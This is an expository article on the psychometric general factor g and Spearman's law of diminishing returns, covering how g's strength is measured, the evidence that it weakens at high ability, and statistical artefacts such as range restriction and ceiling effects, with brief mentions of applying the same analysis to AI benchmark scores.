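# Does general ability fragment at high levels, and what that means for measuring superhuman AI

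## What a general factor is and how its strength is measured

A general factor, or g, is the statistical dimension that summarises the positive correlations among scores on different tests of mental ability. People who do well on a vocabulary test tend to do better than average at arithmetic and at mentally rotating shapes, and g condenses that tendency into one number per person. The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904 after comparing schoolchildren's performance in different subjects. In his data, classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even the least correlated pair, pitch discrimination and music, correlated at 0.40.

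Spearman wrote in 1927 that the general factor, g, explains less of the differences among able people than among others, and psychologists have argued over the claim ever since. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers and outside evaluators also combine AI models' results on many tests into single scores. To follow either argument, readers need to know how researchers derive a general factor from a table of scores and which number falls when they report a weaker g.

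### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per person and one column per test. The tests use different units (words recalled, puzzles solved, seconds taken), so the analyst standardises each score by subtracting the column's average and dividing by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores spread. Every column then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests is the average product of people's standardised scores on them. It is 1 if each person's standardised scores on the two tests are identical, and 0 if a high score on one test goes with neither high nor low scores on the other.

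Eight tests give 28 such correlations. When all of them are above zero, the battery (the set of tests that the same people take) shows a positive manifold. The calculation also works when the test-takers are not human. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies this definition to a table whose rows are AI models and whose columns are benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

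The next step is principal component analysis. The analyst gives each column a weight, with the squared weights summing to 1, and chooses the weights that make the weighted sum of the columns vary most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component, and statisticians call its variance the largest eigenvalue. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so k tests have a total variance of k, and the first-component share is the largest eigenvalue divided by k. A test's loading is its correlation with the component, so a test with a loading of 0.8 shares 64% of its variance with the component. For human test batteries, both Krakauer and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) put the usual share of g at 40 to 60%.

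A simple case shows how the share depends on the correlations. Suppose that every pair among k tests correlates at the same value, r. All tests then deserve the same weight, 1/√k. The variance of the weighted sum is 1/k times the sum of all the entries in the correlation table, which holds k ones on its diagonal and k(k − 1) copies of r elsewhere. That comes to 1 + (k − 1)r, the result that Liu and Lin (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests*, give for the largest eigenvalue. Each of the other eigenvalues is 1 − r. Dividing by k gives

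first-component share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With eight tests, the share falls from 56% at r = 0.5 to 39% at r = 0.3, and each test's loading falls from 0.75 to 0.62. The table below also gives the effective number of dimensions, a measure Krakauer uses too. It is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when all the variance lies in one dimension and k when the variance is spread evenly across k dimensions.

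| Correlation between every pair of eight tests | First-component share | Effective number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 74% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 39% | 4.9 |
| 0 | 12.5% | 8.0 |

Even eight unrelated tests have a first-component share of one eighth (bottom row), because each component then accounts for an equal part of the variance. A share that small is therefore not evidence of a general factor. The share also depends on the number of tests. At r = 0.3, it is 47.5% for four tests and 33.5% for twenty. Comparing the strength of g between two groups therefore requires the same tests in each, or at least a correction for their number. When correlations differ, as they do in real data, putting their average into the formula gives a lower bound on the share, usually a close one if the correlations are all positive.

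### Components and factors

Many studies instead use factor analysis, which looks similar but assumes that an unobserved quantity, the factor, influences the test scores. A component is only a sum of the observed scores. In the factor model, each score equals the test's loading times the factor, g, plus a remainder specific to that test. If this model holds, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

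The Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a chapter of a psychometrics textbook, compares factor analysis and principal component analysis on artificial data with known loadings. It starts with six tests whose loadings run from 0.9 down to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, and multiplies each pair of loadings to get the correlation between the two tests. The correlations range from 0.72 for the top pair to 0.20 for the bottom pair. Factor analysis recovers the original loadings exactly and attributes 45% of the variance to the single factor. Principal component analysis gives loadings from 0.88 down to 0.50 and a share of a little over 52%. Its highest loading is too low and its lowest too high because it is fitted to all of each test's variance, including the part that no other test shares. Factor analysis replaces the ones on the diagonal of the correlation table with estimates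 of the variance each test shares with the others, and repeats the calculation until the estimates settle.

When all k tests correlate equally at r, the single factor's share of the variance is r, and the first principal component's share is r + (1 − r)/k. For eight tests at r = 0.5, the shares are 50% and 56%, and the gap shrinks as more tests are added. Either share will fall if g weakens, but percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

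A well-fitting factor model does not show whether g is a real thing in the head that causes the scores. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) contrasts a set of mediocre thermometers with an economic index. Factor analysis of the thermometers' readings would recover temperature, which causes the readings, whereas an economic index summarises the fortunes of many companies without causing them. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed that tests could correlate positively without any general cause if each drew on its own sample of many small, independent mental processes and the samples overlapped. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a cause or a summary. Its share of the variance is calculated the same way in either case, so researchers can measure whether g weakens without first deciding what it is.

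### A description of a population

The correlations that define g come from comparing people with one another, so g is a property of a population's scores, and its strength depends on who is in the sample. For instance, the correlations are higher when a sample mixes six-year-olds and twelve-year-olds, because the older children do better at nearly everything.

A general factor found across people need not appear within any one person. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults do nine tasks on about 100 days each. Differences between people showed a clear general factor. In each person's day-to-day variation, g was much less prominent, especially after the researchers removed the gradual gains from practice. With those gains removed, the correlations between people predicted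 a person's daily ups and downs no better than that person's own average did, for almost all the tasks.

Correlations between tests let us predict a person's score on one test from their score on another, and a weaker g makes these predictions worse. Take two tests on the IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a person who scores 130 on one of them. If the tests correlate at 0.5, the best guess for the other score is 115. If they correlate at 0.3, it is 109. The lower guess does not mean that people have become worse at the second test, because its average and spread are the same in both cases. With the weaker correlation, more of the high scores on the second test come from people who did not excel at the first. Similarly, if everyone gained ten points on every test, the correlations would not change.

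A weaker g does not necessarily mean lower ability. In Austrian data, test scores rose while g held steady or perhaps weakened. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, compared samples from 2005, 2011 and 2018, with 1,392 people in all. Between 2005 and 2018, scores rose in every domain, by 0.21 to 0.91 standard deviations. The variance explained by a single-factor model fell from 0.908 to 0.892, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the fall may be due to chance. These values come from an index the researchers chose, which runs far higher than the usual first-component share. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) reports that among Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers, scores rose on eleven of twelve subtests between 1992 and 2016, with no detectable change in the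 positive manifold. Both studies compare generations, so they do not test Spearman's claim about able people.

### Ability, difficulty and the item response curve

So far each test has been a single column of scores, as if the scores were equally trustworthy for everyone. They are not, and the reason lies in the individual questions. Psychometricians describe a question by its item response curve, which gives the chance of a correct answer from the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. In the common two-parameter form,

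P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty sit on the same scale. The difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. The other parameter, a, is the slope, or discrimination, and it sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. With a slope of 1, someone one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and someone one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. With a slope of 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. (For multiple-choice questions, analysts often add a third parameter, a floor for lucky guesses.)

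The curve is S-shaped, and its flat top makes easy tests useless for ranking strong test-takers. Suppose two people with abilities of 3 and 4 answer 100 questions with difficulty 0 and slope 2. Their expected scores are 99.8 and 99.97. Both will usually get everything right, and if one loses a mark, it is mostly luck. If the difficulty is 3.5 instead, their expected scores are 27 and 73, and the test reliably ranks them. Psychometricians call a test's precision at a given ability its test information, and here nearly all of the information is at abilities near the difficulty of the questions. A steeper slope doesn't make an easy test better at separating strong test-takers, because a steeper curve flattens out sooner. At difficulty 0, questions with a slope of 1 would separate the same two people slightly better, with expected scores of 95 and 98.

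The formula assumes that one ability figure per person is enough. If people's verbal and mathematical skills differ, two people with the same overall figure can have quite different chances of answering the same algebra question correctly, and no choice of difficulty and slope for that question can account for the difference.

### Lost precision and changed structure

A single score can therefore fail among the strongest test-takers either because the questions are too easy to rank them or because their abilities no longer correlate strongly enough for one score to summarize. The invented scores below, all out of 20, show each problem without the other.

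| Group | Person | Easy verbal | Easy maths | Hard verbal | Hard maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ada | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| A | Ben | 20 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| A | Cal | 20 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| A | Dee | 20 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| B | Eli | 20 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| B | Fay | 20 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| B | Gus | 20 | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| B | Hal | 20 | 20 | 9 | 11 |

On the easy tests, Group A shows only a loss of precision. All four people get full marks, so the tests cannot rank them, but the hard tests put them in the same order on both subjects, with a correlation of 0.99. With hard enough questions, one number per person would describe Group A very well.

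In Group B's hard-test results, only the structure has changed. The scores are well spread and each test ranks the four people clearly, but the correlation between the subjects is exactly zero. Gus, for example, is first in math and third on the verbal test. Even harder questions would not help, because one number cannot represent both rankings. Group B is also no weaker than Group A overall, since both groups have the same set of hard-test scores in each subject, distributed differently among their members.

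Someone with only the easy columns could not tell the two groups apart. If everyone has the same score in a column, it has no variance, and its correlation with anything else is undefined. Krakauer makes this point about AI benchmarks, arguing that a benchmark is useless for factor analysis once the leading models all score near the maximum. Real tests seldom reach that extreme. More often, the best scores bunch near the top while a few people still lose marks. The analyst can then compute a correlation, but it may be lower than the one between the underlying abilities, in which case the test's loss of precision will look like a change in the structure of ability.

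## Evidence that the general factor weakens at high ability

Spearman's evidence that g is weaker at higher ability came from two small groups of children. The average correlation among twelve tests was 0.466 for 78 ordinary children and 0.782 for 22 children with intellectual disabilities, according to Tucker-Drob's *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (2009). If every pair of tests correlated at the group's average, the first principal component would explain 51% of the variance in the ordinary children's scores and 80% in the other group's. Psychologists now call his hypothesis ability differentiation, or Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

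Spearman proposed the idea tentatively. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, note that he gave no real explanation for it, only an analogy with steam engines, which do not run twice as fast on twice the coal. His sample was also small. With 22 children, the 95% confidence interval around a single correlation of 0.78 runs from about 0.54 to 0.91, although an average of 66 correlations is more precise than any one of them. A bigger problem is that Spearman had no group of highly able children. He compared the bottom of the range with the middle, so his claim about the top was an extrapolation.

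Detterman and Daniel revived interest in 1989 with data that reached further up the ability scale. They used the standardisation samples (the people tested to set the norms) of two Wechsler intelligence tests, one for adults and one for children. They divided each sample into five ability groups and averaged the correlations among the subtests within each group. The average fell from about 0.7 in the lowest groups, equivalent to an IQ below 78, to about 0.4 in the highest, above 122. With correlations of that size, the first component of a battery of eleven tests would account for 73% of the variance in the lowest groups and 45% in the highest. An IQ above 122 corresponds to roughly the top 7% of the population, who are able but hardly exceptional.

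### Splitting a sample in two

Many later studies divide one large sample into low and high scorers and compare the strength of g in each. Ian Deary and colleagues did this in 1996 with 10,535 Irish schoolchildren who had taken the eight parts of the Differential Aptitude Tests, and Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, give the results. The procedure has four steps:

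1. Choose one test, such as verbal reasoning, and use it to divide the children into high and low scorers.
2. Set that test aside. Seven remain, covering numerical ability, abstract reasoning, clerical speed, mechanical reasoning, spatial relations, spelling and language usage.
3. Calculate the correlations among the seven tests separately for the high scorers and the low scorers, and extract the first principal component from each table.
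4. Compare the two first-component shares.

| Test used for the split | Share among high scorers | Share among low scorers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 36.2% | 43.6% | 7.4 |
| Space relations | 46.2% | 52.9% | 6.7 |
| Numerical ability | 40.9% | 46.2% | 5.3 |

The share is lower among the high scorers whichever test is used to split the sample. For the verbal split, the shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.26 among the high scorers and 0.34 among the low scorers. Each row leaves out a different test, so the shares are comparable across a row but not down a column. Splitting the sample lowers the correlations in both halves because each half covers a narrower range of ability, so researchers compare the halves with each other and not with the full sample.

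Arden and Plomin warn that splitting people by total score creates negative correlations between the tests. Suppose there are only two tests and everyone in a group has a total of 30. A person with 18 on one test must have 12 on the other, and a person with 20 must have 10, so the tests correlate at −1 in that group whatever their correlation in the population. The effect is milder in a group with a range of totals. Splitting on one test and then discarding it avoids the problem, but this sorts people by a single, imperfect measure of g.

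The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers form the groups. A difference in the spread of scores would alter the correlations by itself, so Deary's team devised a way to form low and high groups with similarly distributed scores. Tucker-Drob, summarizing the study, reports a difference between such groups of only about 2% of the variance, well below the gaps in the table.

Other teams used the same matching method and got very different results. The difference was about 2% among 3,430 university applicants and 12% among 823 Spanish adults who had taken a Wechsler test. Among the 6,359 people aged 2 to 95 in the standardisation sample of the Woodcock-Johnson, an American battery, a single factor explained 52% of the variance in the low group and 29% in the high group. Tucker-Drob also describes a careful 1995 study in which Nesselroade and Thompson compared high- and low-ability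 groups of adult twins, using one twin from each pair, and then repeated the analysis with the other twins. They found the same number of factors and the same loadings in both ability groups.

### Null results and reviews

Arden and Plomin's own study followed British twins who took two verbal and two non-verbal tests at ages 7, 9 and 10. The researchers converted the scores to ranks and then to a normal distribution to remove any skew. They split the sample by score on the test with the highest loading on the general factor, which left three tests for the comparison. They also randomly assigned the twins in each pair to separate samples and analysed each sample on its own.

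Averaged over the two samples, the first component explained about 46% of the variance in the low-ability groups and 42% in the high-ability groups at age 7. The figures were 53% and 51% at age 9, and 54% and 51% at age 10. The component explained more variance in the low-ability group in all six comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant only at age 7.

Arden and Plomin called this scant evidence, though the sample sizes partly explain why it is scant. In one sample, a gap of 3.6 points at age 7 was significant with nearly 2,400 children in each ability group, while a gap of 3.9 points at age 10 was not significant with about 400. Small numbers are less likely to explain the result at age 9, when the second sample had a gap of only 0.4 points with more than 1,500 children in each group.

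Arden and Plomin cite a study of Danish military draftees, with two samples of more than 25,000 each, that did not support Spearman's law. Researchers also found no support for it in standardisation data for later Wechsler tests from the United States, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands.

*Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. On average, correlations between tests and loadings on g fell as ability rose, and this pattern hardly changed over the century. However, according to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (SLODR stands for Spearman's law of diminishing returns), only a little more than half of the studies in the meta-analysis directly confirmed the hypothesis. Critics also objected that the meta-analysis left out recent studies that used newer statistical methods.

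A record like this could come from a real but small effect that many of the studies were too small to detect, or from a statistical artefact that arises with some tests and not others. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) included only methodologically sound studies, 51 in total, with 264,300 participants. Most of the results supported ability differentiation in both children and adults, and the reviewers judged the effects large enough to matter in practice.

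### Letting the loading change along the scale

A median split treats someone just above the median the same as someone at the top. It also sorts people by an observed score, although the hypothesis is about g itself. More recent studies therefore analyze the whole sample together and let the relation between g and test scores change gradually as g rises.

The share of a test's variance due to g could change in three ways, which Sorjonen and colleagues list as the current criteria for Spearman's law. If a test has a loading of 0.7, g has a variance of 1, and the part of the score that g does not explain has a variance of 0.51, then g accounts for 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.51), or 49%, of the test's variance.

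- **A flatter slope.** Each further step up in g may add less to the score. If the slope falls from 0.7 to 0.5 among able people, the share falls to 33%. Statisticians detect this with a quadratic loading, a coefficient on the square of g.
- **More variance that g does not explain.** Able people with the same g may differ more in their specific abilities. If this remaining variance grows from 0.51 to 0.8, the share falls to 38%. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* describes this as a prediction of the differentiation hypothesis.
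- **A skewed g.** The distribution of g may have a long tail of low values and a crowded upper end, so that able people differ less in g to begin with. If the variance of g among them is 0.6 instead of 1, the share falls to 37%.

Results from Sorjonen and colleagues suggest that researchers should not expect all three criteria to be met together. They checked the second and third using scores on 17 ability tests taken by 225 Brazilian high-school students. The estimated g had the predicted skew, but the unexplained variance was smaller among the more able students, the opposite of the prediction. They then cut this data set and three others, on reaction times, Olympic decathlons and incomes, into 2,469 overlapping subsamples. Weighted by size, only 1.3% of the subsamples met both criteria. The Brazilian tests correlated at just 0.15 on average and a single factor fitted them poorly, so these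 data are a weak test of Spearman's law itself.

Most of the positive evidence concerns the first criterion. Tucker-Drob's model, leaving out its terms for age, is

score = intercept + λ₁g + λ₂g² + remainder

where λ₁ is the ordinary loading and λ₂ the quadratic loading. An ordinary factor model is the special case in which λ₂ is zero. Calculus gives the slope of the curve at any value of g as λ₁ + 2λ₂g. With a negative λ₂, the slope is steeper than λ₁ below the average and shallower above it. The share of variance that g explains at that point is

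share = slope² / (slope² + variance of the remainder)

because, over a short stretch of the curve, the slope plays the part of the loading. This also explains why a split sample can suggest two different factor structures where only one exists. Two straight lines fitted to the lower and upper halves of a single curve will have different slopes.

Tucker-Drob fitted the model to data from 6,273 people aged 4 to 101 who had taken a later edition of the Woodcock-Johnson and were chosen to represent the US population. He combined fourteen tests into seven broad abilities, including vocabulary and knowledge, reasoning, processing speed and short-term memory, and analysed schoolchildren, college students and other adults separately. All 21 quadratic loadings were negative, and 11 were significant at the 1% level. The values in the table come from applying the formula above to the coefficients from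 his full model, for people of average age in each sample, and averaging the results over the seven abilities.

| Sample | People | Share 1.5 standard deviations below the mean | Share 1.5 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchildren | 4,057 | 52% | 33% |
| College students | 779 | 54% | 15% |
| Other adults | 1,437 | 77% | 32% |

These points correspond to about the 7th and 93rd percentiles, and the falls match Tucker-Drob's summary of 20 to 45 percentage points. The rows can't be compared with each other because he set the variance of g to 1 in each sample, even though the adults were probably more varied than the students. The size of the fall also differed between abilities within a sample. Among the adults, the share fell from 94% to about 7% for vocabulary and knowledge, but only from 81% to 68% for long-term retrieval.

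A curve can also arise because the test's scale is uneven, for instance when easy questions bunch the top scores together. Tucker-Drob checked for this more carefully than most earlier researchers. He used scores from an item response model, on a scale designed so that ten points represent the same difference in ability anywhere on it, and found no bunching at either end. The pattern was much the same when he kept only the people within one standard deviation of the average, where the tests have the most questions. He could not rule out that the easy and hard questions in a test draw on different abilities.

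### Children, adults and the effect of age

Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, applied a similar model to 17,979 US children tested up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and fifth grade. The tests covered mathematics, reading, science, cognitive flexibility (sorting cards by a rule that changes) and working memory (repeating numbers backwards). In their model, each score depends on g, the square of g, a separate factor for the test's domain, and the interaction between g and that domain factor. The table shows the coefficients on the square of g for four of the seven rounds of testing.

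| Test | Start of kindergarten | First grade | Third grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.015 (n.s.) | −0.128 | −0.092 | −0.120 |
| Reading | 0.095 | −0.146 | −0.015 (n.s.) | −0.001 (n.s.) |
| Science | not given | −0.039 | −0.050 | −0.094 |
| Card sorting | −0.075 | −0.129 | −0.162 | −0.143 |
| Numbers backwards | 0.107 | −0.122 | −0.104 | −0.076 |

Of the 34 coefficients in the whole study, 26 were significantly negative, six were not significant (n.s.) at the 1% level, and two were significantly positive. Both positive ones came from the start of kindergarten.

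The large sample and repeated testing make it unlikely that chance produced the negative coefficients. But the changes over time don't fit well with a simple interpretation of Spearman's law. The reading coefficient went from clearly positive to clearly negative in under two years and then disappeared, which could reflect how hard the tests were for each age group as much as how the children's abilities were organised. Each domain also had only one test, so the study can't distinguish a weaker link between g and reading from a peculiarity of the test.

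Moritz Breit and colleagues covered a much wider range of ages in *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025). They fitted nonlinear factor models to the German standardisation samples of the Wechsler tests, totalling 4,129 people, and pooled the results. Participants ranged from two years old to nearly ninety, and g was weaker at higher ability in every age group, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower*. The effect was fairly stable through childhood, grew sharply from the middle teens to the late twenties and then became more moderate.

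Age had a separate, less regular effect on the link between g and specific skills. The link weakened until early elementary school, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, and weakened again from the thirties to about sixty. There were hints that it strengthened again in old age. A comparison of high and low scorers will therefore mix the effects of ability and age if the groups also differ in age.

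Researchers disagree about whether ability differentiation grows with age. Tucker-Drob found little sign that it does. Breit, Brunner and Preckel (2020), in *General Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Adolescence*, studied 7,127 US students and a second large sample. They found little differentiation overall in the second sample, but in both samples it was greater among older adolescents. If differentiation does emerge late, that could help explain Arden and Plomin's weak results at ages 7 to 10. But Bardach and colleagues' results fit poorly with this explanation, since most of their coefficients were already negative by first grade.

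The German Wechsler results also contrast with the null results for the same family of tests in other countries. Petrova notes that Breit's team used only German data and that the Wechsler tests do not measure some abilities, such as auditory processing. The strength of ability differentiation may depend more on the choice of test battery than on the kind of ability. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, a meta-analysis of 29 samples with 42,207 German children and adolescents, found that it varied between families of tests but rarely between types of ability.

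### How large the effect is

The same meta-analysis gives the best single estimate of the effect's size in young people. The pooled quadratic loading was −0.046 (95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028). The interaction between age and ability was −0.005 and not significant.

The effect of a coefficient of −0.046 builds up along the scale, even though the coefficient is small beside an ordinary loading of 0.7. With these two values and a variance of 0.51 for the remainder, Tucker-Drob's formula gives a slope of 0.84 at 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, where g explains 58% of the variance. At 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the slope is 0.56 and g explains 38%. That is a fall of 20 percentage points, and the ends of the confidence interval give falls of about 12 and 27. For a typical test, the effect would therefore be about as large as the one Tucker-Drob found among schoolchildren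 and much smaller than the one he found among adults.

These figures are larger than most of the gaps in split samples, partly because splitting a sample in half compares people who are mostly near the middle. In a normal distribution, the two halves average only 0.8 standard deviations above and below the mean. Splitting on a single test brings the groups even closer in g. If the test correlates with g at 0.7, the halves average only 0.56 standard deviations above and below the mean of g.

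In the worked example, g still explains over a third of the variance in a typical test even at the 93rd percentile. A person with a high overall score should still expect above-average scores on most of the separate tests.

At high ability, g is harder to estimate from test scores because the two are more weakly linked. An IQ report usually gives a margin of error around the overall score. Petrova reports that Breit's team advises psychologists to adjust this margin for the person's age and ability instead of using the same one for everyone. The meta-analysis of German children likewise recommends estimating reliability separately at different levels of ability.

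Suppose ten tests all have the loading, quadratic loading and remaining variance used above. Where the slope is shallower, the same variation in scores corresponds to a larger difference in g. The 95% margin of error in the estimate of g would be about 7.5 IQ points either way at an IQ of 70, 9.5 at 100 and 13 at 130. The estimate would lose precision even if no one came close to full marks, because g and the scores are more weakly related at high ability.

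### The missing top of the scale

Most participants in these studies had near-average ability. The next table shows how many people each sample should have above two high thresholds if its IQ scores follow the normal distribution.

| Sample | Participants | Expected above IQ 130 | Expected above IQ 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Wechsler samples, ages 2 to nearly 90 | 4,129 | 94 | 6 |
| Woodcock-Johnson sample, ages 4 to 101 | 6,273 | 143 | 8 |
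| Irish schoolchildren | 10,535 | 240 | 14 |
| US children, kindergarten to fifth grade | 17,979 | 409 | 24 |
| Pooled German children and adolescents | 42,207 | 960 | 57 |

Six people spread over almost nine decades of life are too few to show how abilities correlate above an IQ of 145. Even the 57 in the largest data set would be divided among 29 samples that took different tests. Arden and Plomin removed every child who scored more than three standard deviations from the mean, so that extreme scores would not distort the results. That is a sensible precaution in a study of ordinary children, but it also removes the people for whom Spearman's law predicts the weakest correlations between abilities.

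The fitted curves cannot fill the gap because, as Tucker-Drob warns, such functions are a poor basis for extrapolating beyond the data. A quadratic curve with a negative λ₂ must eventually turn downwards. For vocabulary and knowledge among Tucker-Drob's adults, the slope reaches zero at 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 126. Beyond that point, the curve implausibly implies that people with more g know fewer words and facts. A different function could fit the bend in the middle of the scale equally well but level off further up, with some link to g remaining.

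Studies of very able people usually don't test whether g is weaker among them. For example, Tucker-Drob cites a study by Park, Lubinski and Benbow, who followed adolescents in the top 1% for about 25 years. The adolescents' relative scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, a US college admissions test, strongly predicted whether their later achievements were in science and technology or in literature. Specific abilities evidently still matter a great deal at that level. To find out whether g is weaker there than among ordinary people, researchers would need to give both groups the same broad set of tests, with questions hard enough for the top 1%.

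## How skewed tests, ceilings and selection can imitate the effect

Even if researchers gave ordinary people and the top 1% the same broad set of tests, with questions hard enough for both, they would probably find lower correlations in the top 1%. People chosen for high ability differ less from one another in ability, and this lowers the correlations between tests, an effect called range restriction. Critics of Spearman's law have pointed to several other ways a test or sample can weaken correlations at the top even when g influences every test as strongly there as elsewhere.

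### Choosing people who are alike

Suppose every test in a battery follows the factor model, score = λg + remainder. In the whole population, g supplies 0.8 of each test's variance and the remainder supplies 0.2, so λ is √0.8, or 0.89. Two tests have only g in common, so their covariance is λ² times the variance of g. Dividing this by the variance of one test gives their correlation. In a group where g has a standard deviation of s,

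correlation = 0.8s² / (0.8s² + 0.2)

In the whole population, s is 1 and the correlation between tests is 0.80. In a group with half that spread (s = 0.5), g contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to each test's variance. The remainder still contributes 0.2, so the correlation falls to 0.2/0.4, or 0.50. For four equally correlated tests, the first component's share of the variance is then (1 + 3 × 0.80)/4 = 85% in the population and (1 + 3 × 0.50)/4 = 62.5% in the narrower group.

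| Group | Standard deviation of g | Correlation between tests | First-component share, four tests | Loading in raw units | Standardised loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Group with half the spread | 0.5 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Top 1% on g | 0.31 | 0.28 | 46% | 0.89 | 0.53 |

An extra unit of g raises the score by 0.89 in every row, so g affects scores as much among the top 1% as among everyone else. The standardised loading falls only because it depends on the standard deviation of g, which is smaller in each narrower group.

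Splitting a sample at the median avoids the crudest version of this problem. If g follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation in each half is 0.60 of that in the whole sample, so the correlations fall equally in both. The problem returns if g varies more in one half than in the other. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen's argument that the high-ability groups in these studies generally varied less than the low-ability groups, perhaps because of how the tests were designed or how researchers formed the groups. If the standard deviation of g were only about 23% larger among the low scorers, that alone would produce the 7.4-point gap that Deary's team found after splitting the Irish schoolchildren on verbal reasoning.

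Researchers can address this objection by comparing groups with equal spread. When Deary's team did so, the gap shrank to about 2% of the variance. Te Nijenhuis and Hartmann (2006), in *Spearman's "Law of Diminishing Returns" in samples of Dutch and immigrant children*, also found only a tiny difference in the predicted direction between groups with similar variance and reliability. But in the Woodcock-Johnson data, a gap of 23 percentage points remained after matching, so unequal spread can't fully explain the gap. Researchers can also fit one curve to the whole sample, as Tucker-Drob did, because the curve's slope does not depend on how many people are at each point.

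### Questions that are too easy or too hard

Easy questions compress the differences between high scorers because the item response curve is flat at the top, so luck accounts for more of the differences that remain. This can greatly lower the correlation between two tests even when they measure the same ability. Suppose two tests have 20 questions each, all of difficulty 0 and slope 2, and every answer depends only on one shared ability and chance. The tests correlate at 0.62 among people spread evenly between abilities of −0.5 and 0.5, but at 0.25 among people spread evenly between 1 and 2. If every question had a difficulty of 1.5 instead, the correlation would be 0.25 for the average group and 0.62 for the able one.

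Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the “Law of Diminishing Returns”*, looked for this reversal in real people. They extended Spearman's idea of g as mental energy to weight-lifting. With a moderately heavy weight, a boost of energy helps a weak person a lot but hardly helps a strong person, who can lift it anyway. With a very heavy weight, the weak person still can't lift it with the boost, but the strong person may be able to. A competition that used only moderate weights would not find the best lifter. Fogarty and Stankov argued that ordinary intelligence tests have the same weakness, and that harder tasks should produce higher correlations among able people than among others.

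Their first study involved 45 boys, aged 15 on average, at an Australian private school. On a school aptitude test, 25 had scores equivalent to an IQ above 112 and 20 had scores equivalent to one below 88. The boys took four tests:

- finding simple shapes hidden in a complex figure
- noticing which note had changed when a tune was repeated
- working out which letter in a set had been replaced, and by what
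- following the new order of three notes

The boys also did the tests in pairs, with one visual and one musical task running at the same time, and learned only afterwards which to answer first. The researchers combined each pair of tests into one score and analysed the two scores together with the boys' aptitude results.

| Condition | Ability group | Average correlation among the three scores | First-component share |
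|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | High | 0.34 | 58% |
| One task at a time | Low | 0.12 | 39% |
| Two tasks at once | High | 0.51 | 67% |
| Two tasks at once | Low | 0.01 | 37% |

In both conditions, the differences were the opposite of what Spearman's law predicts. The first component would account for 33% of the variance in three unrelated scores, so the low group's scores had almost nothing in common. Range restriction does not explain this, because the scores were about equally spread and equally reliable in the two groups.

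The samples are very small, however. The two paired-task scores correlated at 0.44 in the high group (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71) and −0.02 in the low group (−0.46 to 0.43). Fogarty and Stankov report a z statistic of 1.70 for this difference, just above the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64, but the usual formula for comparing two correlations gives about 1.5, which is below it. A test of all three correlations together showed no significant difference between the groups in either condition (p = 0.63 for single tasks and 0.16 for paired tasks).

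The second study used speed tests, in which the questions are easy for everyone and scores vary because people work at different rates. Fogarty and Stankov took 28 high scorers and 29 low scorers from a sample of 179, mostly psychology students in Sydney. In the four tests, people compared numbers, searched strings of letters, matched colours with colour words and paired digits with symbols. The first component explained 60% of the variance in the high group and 58% in the low group, and the correlations did not differ significantly between the groups.

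With so few people, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. Researchers need about 275 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a single correlation from 0.5 to 0.3. The two studies show that the usual pattern does not appear with every kind of test, but they are too small to establish that it reverses with harder ones.

Fogarty and Stankov's criticism of the earlier evidence is stronger than their own data. Neither of their low groups included people with very low ability, and they suspected that Spearman's law depends on such people. They quote the uncorrected average correlations that Detterman and Daniel obtained in 1989. From the lowest of five ability groups to the highest, these were 0.42, 0.29, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.22 on the children's Wechsler test, and 0.56, 0.37, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.26 on the adult version. On each test, nearly two-thirds of the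 total fall comes between the lowest group and the next, and the correlation does not fall between the top two groups.

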